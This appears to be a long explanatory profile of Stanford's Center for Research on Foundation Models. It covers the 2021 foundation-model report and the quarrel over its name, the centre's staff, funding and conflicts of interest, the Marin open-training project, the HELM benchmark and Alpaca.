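# The researchers of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models: their work, public positions and departures

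## Who runs the centre, who has worked there and who has left

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University studies, tests and builds large AI models and advises governments on them. Percy Liang, a computer scientist, has directed it since it opened in August 2021. It is part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and its members come from more than ten departments and include lawyers, economists and medical researchers as well as computer scientists. They coined the term "foundation model" for systems like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A developer trains such a model once, at great expense, and many other people adapt it to their own purposes. Stanford CRFM's *About Us* lists four lines of work: technical research, applications in fields such as law and biomedicine, the study of societal impact,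 and AI policy.

### From a copy of GPT-3 to a research centre

Liang was sceptical of large language models until GPT-3 changed his mind. He had worked on semantic parsing, which translates sentences into formal logic, and on adversarial tests that showed how easily language models fail. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast, he told the Stanford linguist Chris Potts he was surprised that a system trained only to predict the next word could answer questions, summarise documents and translate. He was most struck by in-context learning, in which a model attempts a new task described in the prompt without any retraining. Earlier models such as Google's BERT had raised scores on standard tests but had not impressed him in the same way, and he said he "would not have started a center based on BERT".

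The first plan was to train a copy of GPT-3 at Stanford. Liang traces it to a quick, half-whimsical talk with Chris Ré, a colleague in computer science. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast, Rishi Bommasani, who was a new doctoral student when the plan began, credits Ré with the idea and dates it to the winter of 2020–21. He says the plan stalled because the team started with GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier, smaller model, as a warm-up. That took six or seven months, and in April 2022 the team was still working on the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

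Models with 124 million parameters trained without visible problems, but at 355 million some runs crashed partway through because values inside the network grew too large. The small models had the same flaw, but the team had stopped training them before it showed. One important fix was to run a single multiplication, in the part of the network that relates words to one another, at full numerical precision and the rest at half precision. The team found the problem partly by comparing its code with the public code of EleutherAI, a grassroots research group. Bommasani said companies that trained such models had found their own fixes but "weren't writing them in their papers". Siddharth Karamcheti, a doctoral student, and Laurel Orr, a postdoctoral researcher, led this work under the name Mistral (no relation to the French AI company). Deepak Narayanan, another student, brought experience from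 an internship at the chip maker Nvidia.

Meanwhile, Liang was talking to colleagues across the university and had come to think that replicating one model was too narrow a goal. Academia could not match OpenAI or Google in scale, but it had no product to sell, and it had economists, lawyers and doctors. So the centre would evaluate, document and criticise models. It would also train some of moderate size, perhaps 20 billion parameters, because some behaviour worth studying does not appear in small ones. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), the launch announcement of August 18, put the membership at more than 175 researchers and gave the concentration of computing and expertise in industry as a reason for building open tools. Liang did not want the effort to stay at Stanford permanently. In Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research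 on Foundation Models* (2022), Potts quotes him hoping for something "governed in a much more decentralized way".

Fei-Fei Li, John Etchemendy, Christopher Manning and James Landay founded HAI, the institute that houses the centre, in 2019. On May 4, 2026 the university announced that HAI would merge with Stanford Data Science, keep its name and have Landay as its director. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) lists the study of foundation models among the institute's existing centres and announces no change to CRFM or its leadership. The merger also brings Marlowe, a university computing cluster, into the institute, which could matter to CRFM because companies have supplied part of its computing.

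### The 2021 report and the quarrel over its name

The centre introduced itself with *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report of more than 200 pages. The standard definition of a foundation model comes from this report, which defines it as any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. Developers generally train such a model by self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, they hide a word in a sentence, have the model guess it, and check the guess against the original.

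The report uses two ideas to explain why these models matter. Emergence means that abilities appear in training without anyone building them in. Homogenization means that many applications are built on the same few models. Together they lead to the report's central worry, which is that every product built on a model inherits the model's defects, and nobody can say with confidence where those defects are because nobody designed the model's abilities piece by piece.

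More than 100 people wrote the report, which has 26 sections. Liang suggested that researchers in each field write one page on how these models related to it, but they all wrote more. Bommasani, the lead author, spent the summer of 2021 combining the results into one document, setting a common standard for the sections and linking them. Liang was the last-named and corresponding author.

The word "foundation" drew more public argument than anything else in the report. At the centre's first workshop in August 2021, Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, objected that the authors had "renamed something that already had a name", namely large language models. Tech Brew (2021) reported that some critics suspected an attempt to give those models a clean slate. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, the computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik (2021) accepted that big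 pretrained models were useful but took the name to suggest a basis for all AI research. He argued that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that models trained on text alone were therefore "castles in the air".

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) argued that GPT-3 has nothing like the reliability of an operating system, which programmers can build on because it stores and retrieves files correctly essentially every time. When they gave GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, it continued the story by having the person drink it and die. They also used a sentence from the report to question its title, asking why the Stanford researchers call this a foundation if they admit that they do not understand its quality.

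Bommasani and Liang (2021) replied that October in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, on the same website where the centre published its critics' essays. They explained that the members had held a tournament of candidate names, rejecting "base model", "platform model" and "pluripotent model", among others. They considered "language model" too narrow because the class also covers models of images, code and proteins, and thought "pretrained model" implied that everything interesting happened after pretraining. They had deliberately avoided "foundational" because it suggests fundamental principles, whereas a foundation is only the part that comes first and is useless until someone builds on it. They also wrote that foundations can be shaky and that the existing ones were.

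This answers Malik's main charge fairly well, since the researchers plainly say they are not claiming a foundation for AI as a whole. Their answer on grounding is weaker, because they cite models trained on captioned images and on video with transcribed speech, which is still some distance from acting in the world. The dispute with Marcus and Davis is over whether "foundation" describes a model's position or its solidity. The researchers' reply relies on the first meaning, but they had also chosen the word in their report for its connotations of stability, safety and security, so the critics did not invent the second. Several of the failures that Marcus and Davis listed, such as poor arithmetic and the inability to consult a database, were true of the models of 2021 but no longer fairly describe the best ones.

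The suspicion that the new term was a rebranding is harder to settle. Bommasani and Liang conceded that it might obscure the history of criticism attached to the old one. They argued that it should instead make that criticism more prominent, because a flaw matters more in a model that other systems are built on. Bommasani later complained that critics seldom engaged with the report's text. That may be true of critics on Twitter, but Marcus and Davis quote the report repeatedly.

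### The people and their posts

Of the seven people most closely tied to the centre's work, only David Hall has a public profile that places him outside Stanford. The other six have stayed, changed post, finished a degree or have no clear record of a later job.

Liang has been director throughout. Stanford HAI's page *Percy Liang* also lists him as an associate professor of computer science and a senior fellow of the institute. Tatsunori Hashimoto, a co-author of the 2021 report, is an assistant professor in the same department. According to his Stanford HAI profile, he uses statistical tools to make machine learning more robust. In 2023 he led work on Alpaca, a low-cost imitation of a commercial chatbot, with Liang and several students.

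Bommasani's new title does not necessarily mean he has left the centre. A 2024 conference biography on Sched lists him as its "society lead" while he was still a doctoral student under Liang and the linguist Dan Jurafsky. News coverage collected on Stanford HAI's page *Rishi Bommasani* still used that title in August 2025. He has since finished the doctorate, and on his website he describes himself as a senior research scholar at HAI, the centre's parent institute. He also mentions his work on AI policy for California and the European Union. Neither the HAI page nor his website gives a date for the change of post.

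Kevin Klyman came from technology policy, including a fellowship at United Nations Global Pulse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's page on him describes him as a researcher at both CRFM and Harvard's Belfer Center who was studying for a joint law and master's degree at Harvard and Stanford. Stanford FSI's page on him lists him in the master's class of 2025, but that doesn't show whether he kept his research post. He co-wrote an HAI article on AI transparency in December 2025, but it doesn't give his job title.

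Three engineers built much of the centre's software:

- **Tony Lee** was an author of the 2021 report and of the first post on HELM, the centre's public system for testing models. Stanford CRFM's *Blog Posts* has his name on entries from November 2022 to May 2024 and does not record a later job.
- **Yifan Mai** worked at Google and Coursera before Stanford. In April 2025 he was a research engineer at CRFM and HELM's lead maintainer, according to SCAI's *Yifan MAI* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI. His entry in Stanford Profiles lists papers but no post, so April 2025 is the last firm date for him.
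- **David Hall** co-founded Semantic Machines, a conversational-AI company that Microsoft bought, and was later research engineering lead at CRFM. The Org's *David Hall* now has him on the technical staff of Open Athena, leading Marin, the open model-building project that he helped to create at Stanford. That profile carries no date, so it establishes the move but not when he made it.

Authorship does not reliably show who works at the centre. Hall's name last appears on the centre's blog in June 2023, yet he later helped create Marin there. Karamcheti and Orr are also missing from later posts, but this does not show that they left for a company or another university. Most of the centre's contributors are students and postdoctoral researchers, who would normally move on regardless of their opinion of the centre.

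### What the affiliated professors do

The centre's other professors hold their posts in their own departments, so "member of CRFM" can mean anything from running a project to writing a few pages. Stanford HAI's 2024 poster *Foundation Models* names 14 principal investigators, including Liang, Hashimoto, Ré, Manning, the political philosopher Rob Reich and the law professor Daniel Ho.

Reich worked on the ethics and political economy of the models, including what happens when a few companies control something so many others use. In May 2022 he joined Liang, Bommasani and the philosopher Kathleen Creel in calling for shared norms on when to release a model, so that companies would not each decide alone. Bommasani credits him with insisting that the centre keep its distance from industry. Ho studied the copyright and privacy questions that models raise. He also helped build the Pile of Law,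 a 256-gigabyte collection of legal texts for training, and LegalBench, a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks, and has co-written many of the group's submissions to the US government.

Manning was among the first people Liang approached about copying GPT-3. He co-wrote the language section of the 2021 report, and later worked on the Pile of Law and on a biomedical language model. Jurafsky is not among the poster's 14 investigators, but the author list that Bommasani and colleagues published on the centre's website includes him. He also influenced the centre's policy work indirectly, as Bommasani's co-adviser. Jurafsky pointed out that the report was odd as scholarship, because scientists usually describe a paradigm once it is over and this group was trying to do so near the start.

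### Money, free access and Together AI

The centre tests and grades the products of companies that support it. On its website, Stanford CRFM names four supporters: Google, the McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Futures and HAI itself. It also thanks AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Microsoft for credits, meaning free use of their models, and Microsoft, Google and Together for computing. The list gives no amounts or dates. The published summary of HELM names six developers whose models it covered, and five of them (OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Cohere and AI21) are on the list, while the sixth, Meta, is not.

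Some of this is hard to avoid. Running thousands of test questions through a commercial model costs money, and free credits let a university test models it might otherwise skip. But a company can withdraw credits after a bad result, and researchers who know this may choose gentler tests or soften their wording without consciously deciding to. Potts also raised with Liang the worry that teachers may hold back for the sake of students who go on to jobs at these companies.

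Liang said CRFM would treat a dangerous model as computer security researchers treat a hole in a program, by telling the maker first and going public if the maker did not fix it. Potts then asked about a company that has invested heavily in a model and refuses to withdraw it after learning from the centre that it is unsafe. Liang said it would be interesting when that came up, and added that companies know more than outsiders about actual harms. His answers described an attitude in 2022 and did not set a binding rule.

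Liang has a more direct company tie, as a co-founder of Together AI, which sells computing and access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company therefore stands to gain if governments and customers come to favour open models, which Liang argues for in public. Together also gives the centre computing. The supporters' list includes Together but does not mention that the centre's director co-founded it, and his HAI profile leaves the company out. Neither page describes a rule that would keep him out of decisions affecting Together.

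Disclosure has improved in one respect. In April 2022 Bommasani said that the funding had not shaped the 2021 report but that the authors could have addressed it openly. A later version has a conflict-of-interest note naming Google, Microsoft and the McGovern Foundation as funders as of July 2022. HELM's testing method is a stronger safeguard. It puts every model through the same conditions and publishes the raw prompts and answers, so an outsider who suspects favouritism can rescore the results. This protects against favouring one model in the testing, but much less against bias in the choice of tests, where a bias towards funders or open models would be harder to see.

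## Percy Liang's case for building AI models in the open

In 2022, Liang wanted a review board to advise companies on which outside researchers could study their models. Four years later, he argues that the public should see a model's data, code and failed experiments while its developers are still training it. He and David Hall created Marin to work that way.

### From supervised access to open development

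In May 2022, AI developers released their models on different terms. EleutherAI and Meta shared theirs widely, OpenAI let the public use its models only through its own servers, and Google released only papers about its largest models. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) objected less to any one of these policies than to each developer choosing its policy alone. They argued that a single careless release could do serious harm, and that developers who did not share what they learned would each have to rediscover the same dangers.

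They proposed a board with members from companies, universities and civil society, which would handle requests one at a time:

1. A developer announces which models researchers can apply to study and which questions it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a short proposal with a plan for managing the risks.
3. At least three reviewers, including the developer, assess it, and the board recommends approval, rejection or delay.
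4. The developer decides.
5. If the answer is yes, the developer provides the access, which could be anything from running a test on the researcher's behalf to handing over the weights.

These decisions would lead to common norms. A company could still ignore the board's advice, but it would have to do so publicly. Liang and his co-authors also wanted access to widen in stages, and models to meet a safety standard before reaching the general public. They warned that releasing every model might be acceptable in 2022 but not later.

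By late 2024 Liang was talking more about secrecy. According to notes on his lecture *Open-Source and Science in the Era of Foundation Models* (2024), he told students that openness had fallen almost as fast as capabilities had risen. In an interview with Air Street Press, *Percy Liang on truly open AI*, he called Llama 3 and Mixtral "open-weight" rather than open source, because a model is open source only if outsiders have full information about its data and the code that processed it. In the published abstract for *Marin*, an invited talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Liang (2026) complained that scientists and the public know little about how developers train the leading models, including open-weight ones.

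Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, made a similar case on August 4, 2026, in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*. The article quotes only James Landay, the institute's director, so it is only indirect evidence of Liang's view.

Landay argues that downloaded weights let people run a model but not find out what went into it or why it behaves as it does, so outsiders cannot reproduce or properly challenge the developer's work. He adds that the big advances in AI, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), came from published research. He also says that a few closed companies can decide who gets access to AI, what it costs and whose values it reflects. He thinks universities should build the alternative, because they can work on projects that outlast a product cycle and without expecting revenue.

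The first premise is the strongest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. The historical premise only partly supports Landay's argument. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a paper, which is a good argument for publishing methods but does not show that developers must publish their training data too.

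Companies may stop releasing even the weights. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that free releases almost certainly lose money, and that companies make them because of overinvestment, prestige, lax regulation and the lead held by OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that overtook them might well stop. Researchers who had only ever received finished weights would then have no training recipe to build on.

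### How an experiment runs at Marin

Hall and Liang began Marin at Stanford in 2024 and announced it in May 2025. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab", meaning it shares the whole process as well as the product. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) counts it among the few fully open projects, with EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Some of these had already published training logs and unfinished versions of their models. Marin also makes its working discussions public as they happen.

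Anyone following an experiment can watch it go through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** A researcher opens an "issue", a public discussion page on the code-hosting site GitHub, and describes the question. Marin records all its experiments this way.
2. **Discussion.** Team members and outsiders comment on the plan, and they can go on commenting once training starts.
3. **Forecast.** Before a large run, the team posts the loss it expects. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better.
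4. **Run.** The software records the settings, code version and datasets, and the training curves appear live on a public logging site.
5. **Conclusion.** The team writes down what it learned and links it to the issue and the log.

One entry in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* compares ways of turning web pages into plain text for training. It links to the original issue and the training logs, and concludes that keeping some of a page's formatting lowers the loss on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts. Another entry calls its result a loose end that someone should pursue, a kind of remark that published papers seldom include.

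### The 8B and 32B models

Marin's first goal was to match Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, using only open data and code. Google donated the use of its TPU chips. In Marin's published scores, the finished base model (the model before it is trained to follow instructions) beat Llama on 14 of 19 tests, tied on two and lost on three, with an average of 66.6 against 65.3. Some of the leads are tiny. The team also acknowledges that public training data contains questions from many of these tests, and points out that Llama has the same problem. The scores therefore suggest that the model is about as good as Llama, which was the aim, but they are only weak evidence that it is better.

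The team changed the data and settings repeatedly during the run, as new datasets and chips became available, and logged its mistakes, including a running average that Hall had calculated the wrong way round. Near the end, the training loss rose slowly when it should have been falling. The researchers eventually traced this to values in the output layer that were growing without limit. They fixed it by adding a small penalty called z-loss, which they have used in all their later large runs.

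The 32-billion-parameter model was far harder to train. Training started in June 2025 on chips that Google could take back at any moment, when the team was down to one full-time engineer. The loss kept spiking. At first the model recovered each time, and people following the run disagreed in public about whether it would fail. The team limited the size of each adjustment to the weights, then also skipped the most unusual adjustments. By step 80,000 neither measure could contain the spikes. The team rebuilt the stored state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, but this helped for only a few thousand steps. Switching to another optimiser, Muon, also failed.

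The team fixed the spikes by changing attention, the part of the network that relates words to each other, where the centre's copies of GPT-2 had also gone wrong. Attention multiplies a "query" vector for one token by a "key" vector for another, and if these vectors grow too large, the results become extreme. The team moved the old weights into a network with QK-Norm, which rescales both vectors before the multiplication, and continued training. Loss rose briefly, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and stopped spiking.

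Other labs had already reported that QK-Norm helped, so secrecy was not the obstacle this time, as it had been with GPT-2. The Marin team admitted in its public log that it had been "too proud, too foolish to try" it.

A second problem better supports the argument for open data. Near the end of training, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but did much better when the same questions came in a different format. The Marin team traced this to an old copy of a maths dataset that contained the test's own questions. Because the model had learned them in one format, it did poorly when tested in the usual one. The team discarded that stage of training and repeated it with clean data and a better shuffling method, and the score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. Someone with only the weights would have seen the strange result but couldn't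 have found its cause. A closed lab could have found it internally, but outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

How the final model compares with others depends on the tests. In Marin's own write-up, it beat OLMo 2 32B, the previous best fully open model, on 14 of 19 tests, but beat Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B on only 9. *Training Marin 32B* (2025), published by Google but written by the Marin team, reports that it beat Gemma on 24 of 42 tests. The model was weak at advanced maths, scoring 15.3 on a test where Gemma scored 25.8.

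### The move to Open Athena

Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, writes that by this point the project had more or less reached the limit of what one full-time person with borrowed equipment could do. Jeff Hammerbacher, who runs the non-profit Open Athena, offered to take Marin in. He and three others had founded Open Athena in 2024 to bring leading-edge AI to universities. The move took place in the summer of 2025, since Hall still signed as a Stanford research lead that July and wrote in early September 2026 that the move had happened just over a year earlier. Full-time staff then grew from one to ten.

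All of Marin's full-time engineers, who keep the project running, now work for Open Athena, an outside non-profit. Stanford started the project and still supplies researchers, but this arrangement fits poorly with Landay's premise that universities should build the models.

### The 535B run

Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router chooses 8 of 384 experts, and two more experts run for every token. This design lets a model store a great deal without using all of its parameters at every step.

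Dial (2026) writes in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the Marin team received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on July 15, 2026 and had to finish by December. The team allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 for mishaps. Each week the engineers asked whether another week spent making the software faster would produce a better model than starting at once. They started training in August, and pretraining on 18 trillion tokens ended on November 5, almost four weeks before the announced date of December 1.

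A common rule of thumb for the computing used is six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. That gives

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The planned total in Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) was slightly higher, at 2.7 × 10²⁴, partly because it was based on 18.75 trillion tokens. The rest of the difference probably comes from attention operations that the rule leaves out. If every parameter had been active, the total would have been about 23 times larger.

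The same rule gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations for the 32B model, which was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens. The new model has 17 times as many total parameters but took only about twice as much computing to train. Most of the progress between the two models was in efficiency and reliability. The team included QK-Norm and z-loss in the new design from the start, and Hall reports that the on-call engineers didn't need a pager system because the software recovered from hardware failures automatically.

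Data preparation had also changed. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team started with 152 open datasets and removed 2.1 trillion tokens of duplicates. The software also deleted any document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, which should prevent a repeat of the GSM8K accident, though exact matching will miss reworded questions. The team then sorted the remaining data into 200 groups by topic and quality, and ran about 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to draw on each group.

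### Forecasting the result

The forecasts rely on loss falling in a regular way as computing grows. Researchers usually describe this with the curve L = E + A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the computing, E is the loss that would remain however much computing was used, and A and α are numbers that they fit to small runs. For the 535B model, the team trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, at about 1% of the cost of the full run, then fitted a curve to the results and extended it to the size of the full run.

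This works only if the small models are accurate scaled-down versions of the large one. If the team tuned each model by hand, the curve would partly reflect how well it had tuned them, so it uses a formula to set the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. Under Dial's formula, doubling either the network's width or the number of training tokens lowers the learning rate by about a fifth. The small runs also exposed faults, such as the loss blowing up in long training runs without z-loss.

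Earlier forecasts were fairly accurate. For a 129-billion-parameter model in spring 2026, the team posted an expected loss of 2.252 before training, and according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), the actual loss was lower. That model and a later 67B one both finished within 1% of their targets. Loss changes slowly as models grow, so a 1% miss is bigger than it sounds, but it is still a respectable result for a forecast that the team could not revise afterwards.

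It is unclear whether the 535B forecast held. Hall wrote in September that the run was matching its predictions, but it was only a few weeks old then. The forecast is also a weaker test than the earlier ones. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives the predicted Paloma score as a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. The team did update the data mix partway through. A better final score than forecast could therefore mean that the changes helped or that the curve was wrong.

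### Who pays for it

Marin has depended on gifts throughout. Google donated the chips for the 8B, 32B and 67B models, and the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation paid for the 535B run. Jensen Huang led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in openness. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that the company benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Academics also have an interest, because they need open models for their research, and Liang has a financial interest through Together AI.

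Marin has relied a good deal on companies' open releases, including for data, even though the project warns against doing so. About 97% of the 32B model's main training mix came from Nemotron-CC, a dataset that Nvidia released, and Held notes that a handful of labs supplied most of the tokens for the 535B run. Marin also borrowed network designs from Llama and from Alibaba's Qwen.

Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expects Nvidia's money for open models to run out after Huang leaves. The foundation's grant is separate, and Hall says it will support Marin's computing over the coming year, but funding after that is uncertain. After talking to Liang in April, Lambert had predicted in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (2026) that a group of companies would eventually pay for a shared set of open models. Marin would still depend on donors, but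 on more of them. The team's best protection so far is that it can at least change donors, having moved all its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's in 2026, and that another group can pick up the published code and data if the money stops.

### How far behind it is

Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, estimates that the 67B model, called Snowball, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The team based this estimate on ranking Snowball against its peers on a fixed list of benchmarks, where it tied with OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Snowball's average rank was slightly better, 8.13 against 8.93, but under the team's method, two models count as different only if their average ranks differ by at least 4.14. GPT-OSS came out in August 2025, about fourteen months before Snowball, which suggests that the lag is near the upper end of the range.

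Feuer blames part of the gap on a shortage of public data for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Other young labs buy this data privately, but Marin chose not to. Dial replies that a model meant to be people's first choice is worth little unless it is the best, while one meant to approach the frontier loses value only gradually as it falls behind.

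That is reasonable for research on how training works, where scientists can learn from a model they can take apart even if it is a year old. It is less convincing for Liang's broader complaint that the public does not understand frontier models, because some of the behaviour people most want to understand may appear only in the newest ones.

The comparison with open-source software will also take time to assess. Feuer says Snowball was the first Marin model to which researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena contributed substantially. The team released it in October 2026, seventeen months after the project's public launch. Until then, outsiders could watch and comment, but a small group did nearly all the building.

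### Whether openness helps misuse

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* treats this worry as legitimate, even though its author's research depends on open models. Regulators may find a few large companies easier to supervise, and if a model broke into someone's computer, that person would want someone to hold liable.

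Liang's published answer is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote. He and his co-authors ask critics to show the marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Landay adds that criminals can also misuse or break into closed models, in ways outsiders cannot detect.

Marin's current models probably add little marginal risk, since an attacker can download stronger ones from other developers. But this defence depends on Marin being behind, and will weaken if the project succeeds in catching up. It also ignores the risk of publishing the training recipe. Liang and his co-authors observed in 2022 that a sufficiently detailed paper could amount to releasing the model, at least for a group with enough resources to rebuild it.

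Under the staged release they had proposed, people would test a model before deciding who should have it. Marin publishes its code and data recipe before the model exists, so by the time anyone can test the model, only the weights can still be withheld. Training another copy would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which most people can't afford for now.

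## Testing and reproducing models: Lee, Mai and Hashimoto

Until 2022, AI developers mostly chose their own tests, so outsiders could rarely compare two models fairly. For example, the original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test dataset in common. The centre responded with *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which tested 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tasks with the same prompts.

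Tony Lee was one of the paper's three lead authors, with Liang and Bommasani. According to its statement of contributions, he managed and ran all the experiments. The 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one task, took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of chip time for open ones. Lee also made most of the models work with the software. This is fiddly work because models split text into tokens differently and accept prompts of different lengths, so the software has to build each prompt and trim it to fit.

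Yifan Mai built core software for maintaining HELM, wrote documentation and worked on the website. Tatsunori Hashimoto had a smaller part, advising the team that tested how altered questions affect models' performance and helping supervise the analysis of the summarisation results.

### How HELM works

The HELM team divided the possible uses of a language model into scenarios. A scenario combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. The team chose 42 scenarios, 21 of which were new or rare in mainstream testing. For 16 core scenarios, it used seven measures where it could:

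- **Accuracy:** how often the model is right.
- **Calibration:** whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Robustness:** how well accuracy holds up when the question contains typos or other small changes.
- **Fairness:** how well accuracy holds up when, for example, the dialect changes.
- **Bias:** whether the model's text leans on stereotypes or favours some groups.
- **Toxicity:** how often the model writes offensive text.
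- **Efficiency:** how much time and computing the model needs.

The team tested 98 of the 112 possible combinations of measure and scenario, because some measures made no sense for some scenarios. Before HELM, published results covered an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios per model. HELM raised that to 96.0%.

Liang has compared a benchmark to a nutrition label. HELM fits that description because it gives several figures for each model and lets users decide which ones matter to them. To show why accuracy alone is not enough, Stanford HAI's *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* gives the example of a content-moderation tool that could censor marginalised groups because it cannot tell an offensive use of a word from a satirical one.

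The extra measures turned up problems. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 72.6% on questions about stories, the third-best result, but small changes to the text cut its score to 38.9%. Meta's OPT was the most accurate at predicting the text of tweets, but did much worse on African American English than on White English.

Every model got the same plain prompt with up to five worked examples. This matters because changing the details of a prompt can move the same model's accuracy on the same task from 30% to 80%. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that some models would do better with prompts written for them. HELM's scores therefore measure how well models respond to a generic prompt, which may be some way below the best they can do.

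### From a living benchmark to maintenance mode

The full HELM was expensive to run, and a year later the centre released *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a smaller version that measured only capabilities. It added tests in medicine, law and translation but dropped most of the measures that had made HELM unusual. The researchers could no longer test calibration on many newer models because the companies had stopped revealing the probabilities behind each answer. They dropped the robustness and fairness tests because the results mostly rose and fell with accuracy. That was true on average, but TNLG's performance had dropped sharply on altered text, an exception a buyer would want to know about.

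The software has been used beyond its original purpose. Stanford CRFM's documentation page for the project, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists papers that used it to test image, audio and medical models. Mai did much of this work. According to Stanford CRFM, he was first author of two posts in September 2024, one on a Thai exam leaderboard and the other on linking HELM to another testing tool. He also signed the announcement of an Arabic leaderboard in December 2025, so he was still working on HELM eight months after the Singapore conference biography.

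The later leaderboards also relied on industry partners. The luxury-goods group LVMH collaborated on one for long documents, and HAI's programme for companies paid for it. Stanford CRFM reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came first, but no model scored above 0.256 out of 1 on the task of finding one of several identical requests in a long conversation and repeating the answer to it. The ranking correlated closely (0.90) with HELM's general one, so the new test was more useful for showing the models' weaknesses than for ranking them.

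The company Arabic.AI helped produce the Arabic leaderboard, and its LLM-X model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. The choice of tests may therefore be biased here too. The team switched off extended reasoning and excluded models that cannot run without it, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to the best performance available in Arabic.

The 2022 paper promised a "living benchmark" that the centre would keep updating, but the centre stopped doing so on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers now maintain the code when they have time, and the centre will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards, so HELM will not have comparisons of the newest models. Outsiders can still add well-known models and tests to the software, but some existing tests may stop working as companies change or withdraw their models. The policy does not name the volunteers,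 so it is unclear whether Mai is one of them.

### Alpaca

In March 2023, no model freely available to universities followed instructions nearly as well as OpenAI's. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built a low-cost imitation. The team had five students and three professors: Hashimoto, Liang and Carlos Guestrin. Mai helped put the public demo online.

1. The team started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct.
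2. It showed examples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and asked for more. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers, for less than $500.
3. It trained Meta's LLaMA 7B, a small pretrained model, to give those answers. This took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

The widely quoted $600 figure therefore leaves out the most expensive work, which was Meta's pretraining of LLaMA and OpenAI's development of the model that generated the answers.

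The five students evaluated Alpaca by comparing its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. The instructions covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With only 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so either model could be modestly better. The students had also built Alpaca and may have recognised its style, so hiding the labels only partly guarded against bias.

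The experiment showed that a small model could learn the form of a helpful answer quickly and cheaply, but not that it had acquired the stronger model's knowledge. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did, for example by wrongly naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. A judge who reads a short, fluent answer without looking up the facts could easily miss such a mistake. The team acknowledged that its evaluation was preliminary and limited in scale and diversity.

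The team allowed only academic use because Meta's licence for LLaMA banned commercial use, OpenAI's terms banned using its output to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. It published the data and the training recipe, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. The demo had a content filter and a hidden statistical watermark in its text. The team later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and the filter's shortcomings.

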